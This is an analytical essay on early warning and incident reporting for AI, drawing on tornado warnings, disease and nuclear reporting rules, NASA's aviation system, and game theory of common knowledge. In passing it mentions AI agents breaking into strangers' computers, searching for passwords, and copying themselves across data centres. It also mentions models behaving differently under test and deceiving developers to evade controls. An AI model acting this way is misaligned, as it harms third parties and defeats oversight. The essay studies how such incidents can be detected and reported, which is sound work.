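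Most of the evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used regional differences in the share of false alarms in a regression on tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The effect was about as large as that of giving people more notice. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse.

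Their study counts deaths and injuries, which are only indirect evidence of whether people ignored warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of each event about what they had done. Those in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter or any other precaution, yet they did not seem to know that they lived in such counties. When asked how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. People may learn to ignore sirens without keeping count of false alarms, or these counties may differ in some way that the survey missed. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the finding.

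A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. Neither the county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the surveys relied on people's own reports, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false, which may have left too little variation between counties for an effect to show.

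In *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) suggest a different explanation for why people stay put. They interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia in January 2017. The survivors had followed the danger closely, but many had no safe place to go. Eleven of the dead were in two manufactured-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. Twenty-three interviews are too few to overturn a national regression, and they exclude the people who died, who may have behaved differently. Still, if people stayed put because they had no shelter, it would be a mistake to blame false alarms.

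False alarms may erode people's trust in warnings. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, one resident told Nautilus that after so many false alarms she would wait to find out whether the siren was real, though she said waiting was probably the wrong decision. The people in charge don't necessarily need to sound fewer alarms, because they can also reduce the harm each false alarm does.

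One way to deal with a false alarm is to explain it afterwards. Trainor and colleagues found that 41% of people described a false alarm as a reasonable prediction that did not come true, and 35% as a warning given without good cause. The weather service had no channel for telling the public which of these had happened.

Another way is to warn in steps. Before the Georgia tornadoes, forecasters pointed to the danger three days ahead, raised the risk level as the storms came closer, and issued the warning for the first tornado 19 minutes before it touched down. People have to do more at each step, so each step needs better evidence. In the example above, a signal that is real 4.5% of the time justifies a precaution that causes a loss of 1 if the alarm is false. If the loss would be 50, the probability must be about 34%. If the precaution is itself a disaster, as with a nuclear launch, the probability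 required by the formula is close to 100%.

### What could serve as a signal for AI

Developers and government institutes already test models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests can give the longest notice, because testers can run them before a model's release. But a test result shows what a model could do, and is little evidence of whether anyone is about to use it that way. The result alone is therefore closer to a forecast, but it becomes an early warning once release is near or similar models are about to spread.

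Incident databases record what has already gone wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports of AI incidents and of hazards that could plausibly lead to one. It helps people notice when the same failure recurs in different countries, such as a chatbot doubling the dose of a medicine. But its staff learn of an event only after a journalist has, which is too late for anything that spreads within hours.

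Near misses are more informative than accidents because there are more of them and nobody has yet been harmed. They seldom reach the news, so learning about them depends on people reporting their own mistakes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

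The fastest signal would be unusual activity by AI agents, such as an agent that is supposed to be fixing a program but starts searching for passwords, or hundreds of agents that suddenly contact the same outside server. Developers and cloud companies can see this activity in their logs, possibly in time to stop it. Most unusual activity will turn out to be harmless, as in the table above, so the first response should be a minor one, such as pausing one agent while a person reads its log.

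In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results for Mythos and GPT-5.5 on its hacking exercises, which amounted to a warning of a dangerous capability. The GPT-5.5 result also showed that the danger did not depend on one company's decisions about access, which Anthropic could not have shown from its own model, Mythos, alone.

Financial authorities responded most visibly, through the Financial Stability Board's advice in June and August. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the institute's figures, because Anthropic had already announced what Mythos could do. Nobody had decided beforehand which scores should lead to which actions. Almost eight weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement and the board's June warning, far longer than an attacker might need.

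### Deciding in advance

One way to reduce such delay is to set the threshold and the response before there are test results to argue about. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer names a dangerous capability (the "if") and the measures it will take if a test finds that capability (the "then"). For example, a company might promise to restrict a model to vetted customers if it can break into well-defended computers without human help. Mengesha and colleagues compare such tests to tripwires. Developers have to decide in advance who will do what when a model reaches the threshold, but they don't have to predict when that will happen.

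Several frontier developers have policies under which they are supposed to tighten their own safeguards when a model crosses a set threshold. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) lists Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" risk categories and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. These policies cover monitoring and a threshold, but they leave out others who might need to prepare, such as a hospital or a foreign government. Mengesha criticises this inward focus.

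The companies' thresholds also differ a good deal, and Mengesha and colleagues add that no one can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. If one developer raises the alarm and its rival does not, an official cannot tell whether the rival's model is safer or its threshold is higher. A developer that stops at its own threshold may lose customers to one that continues. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. He also cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to contribute together to avert a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the danger point was, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

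Common thresholds would help with this, but not if a capability appears abruptly. A model may fail a test in spring and its successor may pass it easily in summer, with no warning in between. Developers can test more often, during training as well as before release, and set the threshold some way below the level they fear. A lower threshold means more false alarms, which can be justified under the formula when *L* is large. It does not protect against a danger that nobody thought to test for.

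Models may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use. If they do, a test that underestimates a model will tend to do so every time, so repeating it adds little information. The 95% detection rate in the example would then be far too high, and a model's failure to trigger the alarm would be weak evidence that it is safe.

A warning system can partly answer these objections by watching for incidents as well as capabilities. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer during routine work, as agents did in 2026, people can see that something is wrong without agreeing on a test score. Mengesha likewise wants some triggers to depend on effects in society rather than on developers' own technical measurements. But incidents come later than test results, and a system that relied on them alone would be useless against a danger whose first incident is a catastrophe. The World Internet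 Conference's report recommends tests and preset thresholds before release for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, and rapid response for those that are frequent and spread fast.

The two kinds of signal are also more useful together. Suppose tests show that a new model can carry out a certain kind of attack, and that 1 suspicious signal in 100 is now real, up from 1 in 1,000. With the same detection rate and the same rate of false flags, a flagged signal is real 32% of the time instead of 4.5%. The people watching the logs then have reason to take much more expensive precautions than before, provided someone has told them about the tests.

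## Getting those who know to report

The first people to learn of an incident often stand to lose by telling others. When Peru reported an outbreak of cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, estimate Peru's losses in food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the disease cost the country in health and lost work. Similarly, an AI developer that reports that its agent has broken into a stranger's computers may lose customers and have to answer to prosecutors.

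Let *H* be the value of the help that a report brings, and *D* the losses that disclosure brings. Let *q* be the probability that others find out anyway, and *F* the cost of being caught hiding the incident. Reporting pays when

*H* + *qF* > *D*.

*F* includes the ordinary losses as well as any penalty, because a country caught hiding an outbreak also loses tourists. If *H* is 2, *F* is 20 and *D* is 10, a country does better by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 40%. Doubling the help lowers that threshold to 30%. If *H* stays at 2 but other countries react so harshly that *D* rises to 20, the threshold rises to 90%.

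The formula treats a government or company as one person with one set of interests. But a laboratory scientist may gain from publishing what a trade minister would rather hide, and many people obey the law without working out whether they benefit. Still, the drawbacks of disclosure can explain long silences. In November 2002, health authorities in Guangdong told Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia, later named SARS. China did not report it to the WHO until early February 2003, and did not let WHO teams into Guangdong until early April.

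### When outsiders can find out

In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, a country decides how much to spend looking for outbreaks and then whether to report what it finds. If it reports an outbreak, the WHO sends medical help and trading partners impose sanctions, such as import bans. The WHO cannot punish a country for not reporting, but trading partners can restrict trade with a country that has reported nothing, in case it has missed or hidden an outbreak. In 2005, for example, Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries because of bird flu.

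Let *S* be the cost of sanctions after a report and *R* the cost of sanctions on a silent country. Medical help lowers the probability that the outbreak becomes an epidemic from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and an epidemic would cost the country *y*. If the country is sure that it has an outbreak, it reports when

*S* − *R* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*y*.

The right-hand side is the value of the help. On the left, only the difference between the two kinds of sanctions matters, so sanctions on silent countries make reporting more attractive. They have the same effect as *qF* in the simpler formula.

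More accurate medical tests can have the opposite effect. Trading partners take a report more seriously when the test behind it is good, so *S* rises. They also worry less about a country that reports nothing, so *R* falls. Rumours work differently because the country cannot withhold them. When rumours become more reliable and outsiders hear of an outbreak, they punish silence more. In the invented figures below, help is worth 6.

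| | Sanctions after a report (*S*) | Sanctions on silence (*R*) | Difference | Does the country report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 10 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| More accurate test | 12 | 3 | 9 | No |
| Better outside information, outbreak rumoured | 13 | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| Better outside information, no rumour | 9 | 2 | 7 | No |

Better outside information therefore encourages reporting when a rumour is already circulating, but may discourage it when there is none. Malani and Laxminarayan could not determine the net effect in general, but they expect better rumours to discourage reporting less than better tests do. They kept this conclusion in the published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011). Their model assumes, among other things, that a country cannot affect its own risk of an outbreak, and they warn against drawing serious policy conclusions before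 someone extends it.

The model also bears on how hard countries and developers look for problems. A country that doesn't intend to report has little reason to pay for surveillance. An AI developer that must report whatever it discovers may likewise decide not to read its logs closely. One remedy in the model is an outside audit that reveals how risky each country is. The safest countries volunteer for the audit because a good result spares them sanctions. The remaining countries then look worse on average, so the safest of them volunteer too, and under certain conditions this continues until only the riskiest country is left.

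### Meningitis and the price of a report

Reports of meningitis in Africa are a rough test of these ideas. After an outbreak at the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was common. The vaccine cost $55, more than many pilgrims could afford, so governments had a reason not to draw attention to their cases. From 1996 a new international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic, which gave them a reason to report.

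*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compares reports from 54 African countries before and after each policy change. Under the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Once countries could get vaccine by reporting, the share rose by about 6 points a year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, did not show similar changes, although using them as a control reduced the estimated fall to 3.4 points and made it less certain.

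The fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the group of countries with a history of large epidemics. A country with few past cases could plausibly claim to have none, but Saudi officials were unlikely to believe the same claim from a country in the belt. This fits the model, in which staying silent helps a country only if others believe it has no outbreak.

Laxminarayan and colleagues acknowledge that such data cannot prove what caused the changes. The WHO introduced a standard method of reporting at about the same time as the vaccine supply, and this alone could have produced more reports. But better procedures should have increased reporting most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it. The evidence that help encourages reporting is therefore fairly good, though it comes from one disease and from governments that could expect a specific, valuable product in return.

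### Omicron

South Africa's report of a new coronavirus variant in November 2021 is the best-known case of a country suffering for warning others quickly. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) gives the dates of the laboratory work.

| November 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | Health workers in Botswana collect four samples that later prove to contain the variant |
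| 19 | Sequencing of eight South African samples shows a new lineage |
| 22 | Scientists in Botswana tell their health ministry about unusual sequences |
| 23 | The sequences from Botswana appear in an international database |
| 24 | South Africa reports the variant to the WHO |
| 25 | Britain classifies the variant as under investigation and, in response, announces travel restrictions on six African countries |
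| 26 | The WHO names the variant Omicron and classifies it as a "variant of concern" |

South Africa reported to the WHO five days after its first result. With SARS, more than two months passed between Guangdong's report to Beijing and Beijing's report to the WHO. The UK announced travel restrictions a day after South Africa's report, and other countries followed. On 27 November South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa" for its skill at finding variants (DIRCO's *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021)). It added that other countries had found new variants without being treated the same way. In the model, *S* was high for South Africa and *R* was close to zero for countries that had not looked.

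South Africa could hardly have concealed the variant. Botswana's sequences were already public, and scientists in Hong Kong had found the variant in a traveller from South Africa at almost the same time, so the chance of discovery, *q*, was close to 1. South African scientists also had a habit of publishing quickly, whatever a minister thought of the costs. The case fits the model once the high *q* is included, though otherwise the formula suggests that South Africa should have kept quiet. The case would also fit a simpler explanation, that the scientists thought sharing was right.

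The early report helped the WHO and other countries prepare for the coming wave, according to *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments*. The travel bans probably achieved less. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, when Omicron was already dominant there, and by the next day laboratories had found the variant in 87 countries (*Omicron*, a review of the episode). In Iraq, Omicron arrived about a month before anyone detected it and spread despite restrictions on tourists (*Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions*).

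*Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* found, however, that travel restrictions can benefit public health, but warned that they may make countries reluctant to share discoveries. WHO officials had raised the same concern when the bans began, The Washington Times (2021) reported. The concern is plausible but hard to check, because reports that governments withhold can't be counted.

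### Reporting a nuclear accident

The 1986 notification convention requires the state where an accident happened to report it. The state must report an actual or likely release of radioactive material only if the release has crossed or may cross a border in an amount that could matter for another country's safety. The convention covers reactors, fuel plants, waste stores, transport and several other uses of radioactive material.

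The state must notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", and it can notify those countries directly or through the IAEA. The first message gives the time, exact place and nature of the accident. The state must then supply what it knows about the probable cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, measurements in the surrounding area and any steps to protect the public. It must update this information as events develop and answer other countries' questions promptly. The IAEA passes the notification on to its members and to other states at risk, and keeps a contact point open around the clock.

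The first message is short because other countries need to protect people before an investigation is complete. States can mark information as confidential, and recipients must then keep it confidential. For AI, a comparable first message might give the affected system, the time of the incident and what others should disconnect or check, and leave the cause for later.

The convention has several gaps. It requires states to report an accident "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. Each state judges whether a release could matter abroad, and the convention sets no penalty for a wrong or dishonest judgement. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, although the five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would report them. The convention does not require states to report an accident that nearly caused a release.

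In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that reactors produce. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak plant, which reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state reported an accident. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia may not have had a duty to report even if the scientists were right. But the episode shows how much the convention relies on governments being willing to admit accidents.

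### Reporting a disease

The International Health Regulations, which the WHO's member states adopted in 2005 after SARS, have firmer deadlines. National authorities should assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. If an event may be an international health emergency, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. Each country has a permanent office for this purpose.

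Officials decide whether to notify by answering four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, they must notify. They must always do so for a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. The prospect of losing trade tempts a government to stay silent, but the fourth question makes it a legal reason to report as well.

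A deadline that begins with "assessment" leaves some room for argument about when it began. In the Omicron case, 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification would have run out on 22 November if counted from the first sequencing result. South Africa reported two days later. But eight samples may not have been enough for an assessment, and scientists spent the days after that first result checking others from elsewhere in the province.

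The WHO may collect reports from journalists, doctors, laboratories and other governments without waiting for the country concerned to notify it, and can protect a source's identity where there is good reason. It must then ask the country to verify the report, and the country has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request. If the country refuses the WHO's offer to assess the event together, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger justifies it. This makes *q* larger, because a government can no longer keep an outbreak quiet simply by not reporting it.

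The procedure was useful but slow at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan from a statement on the city health commission's website. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. The rules helped the WHO request the right information early, but they could not force China to provide all of it.

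The regulations are also meant to reduce *D*. A country that significantly restricts travel or trade beyond what the WHO advises must explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours. Governments can comply after the damage has begun, as the Omicron bans showed, and the WHO cannot overrule them or compensate the country that reported. The regulations also allow the WHO's director-general to declare an emergency.

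### Telling NASA about a mistake

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the reports started going to NASA, the American space agency, which knows aviation but has no power to punish pilots.

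A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA a description of a safety incident. Analysts read it, remove details that would identify people, and return a dated slip as proof that the person reported. If the report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others. They also add the anonymous account to a public database. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes, which fall outside the programme.

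If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it may still record it, but the slip entitles the person to a waiver of the fine or suspension if they reported within ten days and had no other recorded violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, so a reckless pilot cannot rely on it to escape punishment. In the formula, anonymity makes *D* very small and the waiver supplies *H*.

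NASA has received about two million reports since then. They are good for finding hazards, such as two airports with confusingly similar procedures, but not for measuring how often something happens, because nobody knows how many people don't report. Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed account of an incident may identify the company even without naming it. A neutral collector could combine several incidents or wait some months before publishing, and still send urgent warnings at once. It would also need engineers who understand the systems and do not work for the regulator.

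### What AI laws require

Several governments now require AI developers to report some incidents. The table covers the main rules in the EU, California, New York and China.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Does the report reach other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Possibly within the EU; no duty to tell countries outside it |
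| EU Code of Practice | Providers of such models that sign the code | The same incidents, in more detail | The same authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As above |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services; if people are in imminent danger, an authority such as the police | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state may tell the federal government; no duty to tell other countries |
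| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents, under a text close to California's | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | No duty to tell other countries |
| China, cybersecurity incident reporting measures | Network operators, including online AI services | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | Provincial cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | No duty to tell other countries |

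The EU's code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must show by other means that it meets the Act's binding obligations (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). China also has non-binding guidance on generative AI, which sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels and recommends automatic monitoring of model inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues consider China's requirements better developed for harmful content and ordinary security problems than for catastrophes.

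The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines, although these look strict. In California, a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer may therefore have no duty to report an agent that enters a stranger's computers and reads some files. The EU's code mentions cyberattacks, so its five-day limit is more likely to apply, although the developer could argue that the breach was not serious. None of these rules covers most near misses.

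The penalties are also small compared with what a developer might lose by disclosing an incident. Violations bring fines of up to $1 million in California and up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York. If a developer expects to lose $50 million in contracts by reporting, a $1 million fine would not change its decision even if discovery were certain. But it might report to avoid the larger loss of trust if customers learned that it had hidden the incident. California's law makes that discovery more likely by protecting employees who report serious dangers. Their reports play roughly the same role as rumours in Malani and Laxminarayan's model.

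### Which delays a deadline can shorten

Four dates matter in any AI incident: when it happens, when the developer discovers it, when the people affected hear of it, and when the public does. Suppose the agent in the earlier example enters the foreign ministry's computers on 1 March. The developer discovers this on 20 March, tells the ministry on 10 April and publishes an account on 1 May. The developer has then taken 19 days to discover the incident, another 21 to tell the ministry and 21 more to tell the public.

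If the break-in counts as serious under the EU's code, the developer should tell the AI Office by 25 March. Under New York's rule, it would have to tell the state by 23 March if it recognised a reportable incident on the day it noticed the break-in. California's ordinary deadline would be 4 April, but the break-in probably doesn't meet the state's definition of an incident. All these dates come before 10 April, yet none of the rules in the table requires the developer to tell the ministry. Officials in Brussels or Albany might know about the break-in for more than two weeks while the ministry's staff keep using the same passwords.

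None of the deadlines shortens the first 19 days either, because they begin only when the developer learns of an incident. Only better monitoring or a report from the ministry's own security staff could shorten that period. To reduce this delay, legislators have to require developers to keep and review logs, or hold them responsible for what they should reasonably have noticed. Otherwise, careless developers will notice fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

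The gap between the regulator and the ministry would be easier to close. An AI regulator could be required to forward reports to foreign governments at risk, as the IAEA is for nuclear accidents. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 might carry these reports between the two countries. The developer could also be required to warn the victim directly, which would usually be faster, except when the victim is a foreign security agency that might not believe the warning.

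An open-source agent may have no developer watching its logs. Zhang and colleagues describe how OpenClaw, one such agent, spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. China's national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand a user and delete emails or other important data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. The users had the best information, because the agent was running on their machines. A reporting law aimed only at large developers will not cover these users, so they need somewhere to send voluntary reports, as pilots have.

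### Trade secrets and security flaws

Developers have serious reasons to object to reporting. An honest account of an incident may show competitors how a model works, and show attackers which safeguards failed and how to make them fail again. A company may also fear that its report will be used against it in court.

A confidential channel deals with part of this problem. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets. But a regulator that stores descriptions of every unrepaired flaw in the most capable models becomes an attractive target for spies, and a developer may worry that its own government will use the flaws it reports for intelligence work. Authorities can reduce the danger by asking for less detail about how an attack worked, since most of the people at risk only need to know which system to disconnect.

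Developers can also delay the sensitive part of the account, as is customary with software flaws. They could warn the victims at once, give the regulator the technical details in confidence, and publish the full account after the repair. If other developers' models share the weakness, they remain exposed during the delay. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, have agreed to share information about risks with one another, so a warning could reach them before it reaches the public. Developers outside the forum would need to be warned some other way.

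Protection from liability is the most contentious remedy. Under the EU's code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason for silence but doesn't stop a court from using the underlying facts. A broader immunity would encourage more reports, but it could leave victims without compensation and let a negligent company escape liability by confessing first. The aviation programme avoids most of this problem because it excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI would waive regulatory fines for near misses that a developer reports promptly, but leave victims free to sue for actual damage. Developers would still have a reason to hide the worst incidents, so the law would have to rely on outside detection and penalties much larger than $1 million for those.

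## Common knowledge of an emergency

Suppose the technology ministers of ten countries each receive the same confidential report that an AI agent is copying itself between their countries' data centres, and that only a simultaneous shutdown in all ten would stop it. A minister who acted alone would disrupt her own country's hospitals and banks without stopping the agent. Each minister believes the report but doesn't know who else has seen it, so she waits.

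The ministers have *private knowledge*, meaning each knows a fact without knowing whether the others do. *Shared knowledge* goes a limited number of steps further. If an aide tells each minister in confidence that the other nine have read the report, she knows that her colleagues know, but she can't be sure they know she has been told. With *common knowledge*, everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The ten ministers would have it if they met and the chair read the report aloud.

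The philosopher David Lewis used common knowledge in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people can rely on practices such as driving on the right. In his account, an event such as the chair's reading is enough if it gives each person reason to believe the fact and to believe that the others have the same grounds for it. Nobody has to think through an endless list.

Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, defined common knowledge exactly in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). A fact is common knowledge if it is true in the actual situation, in every situation that somebody cannot rule out, in every situation that somebody could not rule out if one of those were real, and so on.

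A public statement can matter even when everyone already knows what it says. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) explain why with an old puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes. Alice has worked out that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, known that his own forehead was muddy, and said yes the first time. Bob has reasoned the same way about her. Before the announcement, neither could assume that the other knew of any mud. If the father had told each child privately, they would have learned nothing useful.

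### Why confirmations do not help

The ministers may fail to coordinate even if they write to each other and ask for confirmation. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that this can happen however many confirmations arrive. In the version here, two governments, A and B, must decide whether to halt a system they both run. It uses the payoffs from *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996), with the penalty for a failed attempt set at 2.

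| | Both halt | Only one halts | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 1 each | −2 for the one that halts, 0 for the other | 0 each |
| False alarm (all is calm) | −2 each | −2 for the one that halts, 0 for the other | 0 each |

There is a 10% chance of an emergency, and only A can see whether there is one. If there is, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each official sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

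If all is calm, A continues, because it would lose 2 by halting, whatever B did. If B has received nothing, either all is calm or A's first message got lost. The probability of calm is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01), or 99.9%, so B continues too.

Suppose A sees an emergency, sends the first message and hears nothing back. Either the message got lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and B's confirmation got lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. It is slightly more likely that the message got lost, at 0.01/0.0199 = 50.25%, in which case B has received nothing and will continue. Even if B would halt after receiving the message, A can expect at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 = −0.51 from halting, so it continues.

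The same step works for every later message, numbered in the order in which the computers send them. If a government continues while it waits for message *k*, then its partner, which has sent message *k*, continues while it waits for message *k* + 1. From the partner's point of view, message *k* probably got lost, again with a probability of 50.25%, in which case the first government is still waiting for it and will continue. Halting would therefore give the partner an expected payoff of at most −0.51. B continues while it waits for message 1, so A continues while it waits for message 2, B while it waits for message 3, and so on without end.

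After twenty messages, both governments know that there is an emergency, and each knows through many levels that the other knows. They still do nothing, because the emergency is not common knowledge by Aumann's definition. Each government doubts whether its last message arrived, and a chain of such doubts leads back, one message at a time, to a situation with no emergency. Morris and Shin point out that this holds even if calm was unlikely beforehand, provided the messages are reliable enough.

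Real officials would probably not reason this way. People find it hard to follow more than two or three levels of who knows what, so most would presumably stop after several confirmations. But officials with a lot to lose do worry about whether their partner will act, and another confirmation does not settle that.

### The two generals

Rubinstein's game is closely related to an older puzzle, the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but whoever attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. Halpern and Moses prove that no exchange of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose a plan guaranteed one after some number of delivered messages. The sender of the last message would attack without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general would have to attack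 even if it didn't. The plan would therefore work without that message. The same argument removes each earlier message until none are left, but a general who has received no message cannot know that there is a plan. *Common knowledge revisited* states the general rule that where messages can fail, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any communication.

The proof assumes that coordination must be guaranteed, but an emergency response doesn't need a guarantee. Morris and Shin consider generals who can commit in advance to a simple plan, in which the first attacks when he sees that the enemy is unprepared and the second attacks when he gets a message. They calculate that with a 1% chance of the message being lost, the attack succeeds 99% of the time that the enemy is unprepared. The problem returns when each general can reconsider on the night and would rather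 the other attacked alone than attack alone himself. Governments are usually in this position, because a promise to halt is hard to enforce on a state that has changed its mind.

### How an announcement helps

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines a more attainable standard, *common p-belief*. A fact meets it if each person thinks the fact has probability at least *p*, thinks with probability at least *p* that all the others do too, and so on at every further level. In the halting game, a government that is sure of the emergency should halt if the probability *p* that its partner will halt is above two-thirds, because then *p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0.

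The governments can reach this level by sending fewer messages. Suppose A sends one message and B's computer is set not to reply. A knows that the message had a 99% chance of arriving, so it can expect 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 from halting. Once B has the message, it knows that A is halting and halts too. The emergency is now common 0.99-belief, whereas with automatic confirmations it never becomes even common ½-belief. Confirmations cause the problem because a sender who doesn't receive one always suspects that its own message got lost. But a single message works only if both governments have agreed that it is enough, because if each expects the other to ignore it, both will continue.

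Governments could also change the payoffs. Morris and Shin consider a game in which a side loses as much by staying out while the other acts as it would by acting alone. If A halts in an emergency and B continues, both lose 2. Suppose the two sides use the original exchange, with all its confirmations, and B will halt on any message. If A hears nothing after its first message, its expected payoff from halting is still −0.51, but its expected payoff from continuing is now −2 × 0.4975, or about −1, so A halts. A penalty for carrying on alone can therefore make even a badly designed exchange work, although somebody would have to impose it.

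Private contacts become even less useful with more than two governments. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that coordination can still fail when players meet in smaller groups but never all together. A mediator can help by informing both players in the same way, as in *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*. In Rubinstein's game, by contrast, one player learns the news from the other. If the mediator's messages are reliable enough, both players can choose the riskier and more rewarding action.

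A public announcement, such as a WHO emergency declaration, does this for everybody at once. Suppose an announcement reaches each of the ten ministers with a probability of 99%, independently of the rest. A minister who hears it can be 0.99⁹, or 91%, sure that the other nine have heard it too. That is well above the two-thirds required by the payoffs of the halting game, so a joint shutdown makes sense. With a hundred countries the figure would fall to 37%, and the announcement would have to reach each country with a probability of about 99.6% to bring it back up to two-thirds. The announcement should therefore go out through several channels, and ideally the receivers should be able to see one another receive it.

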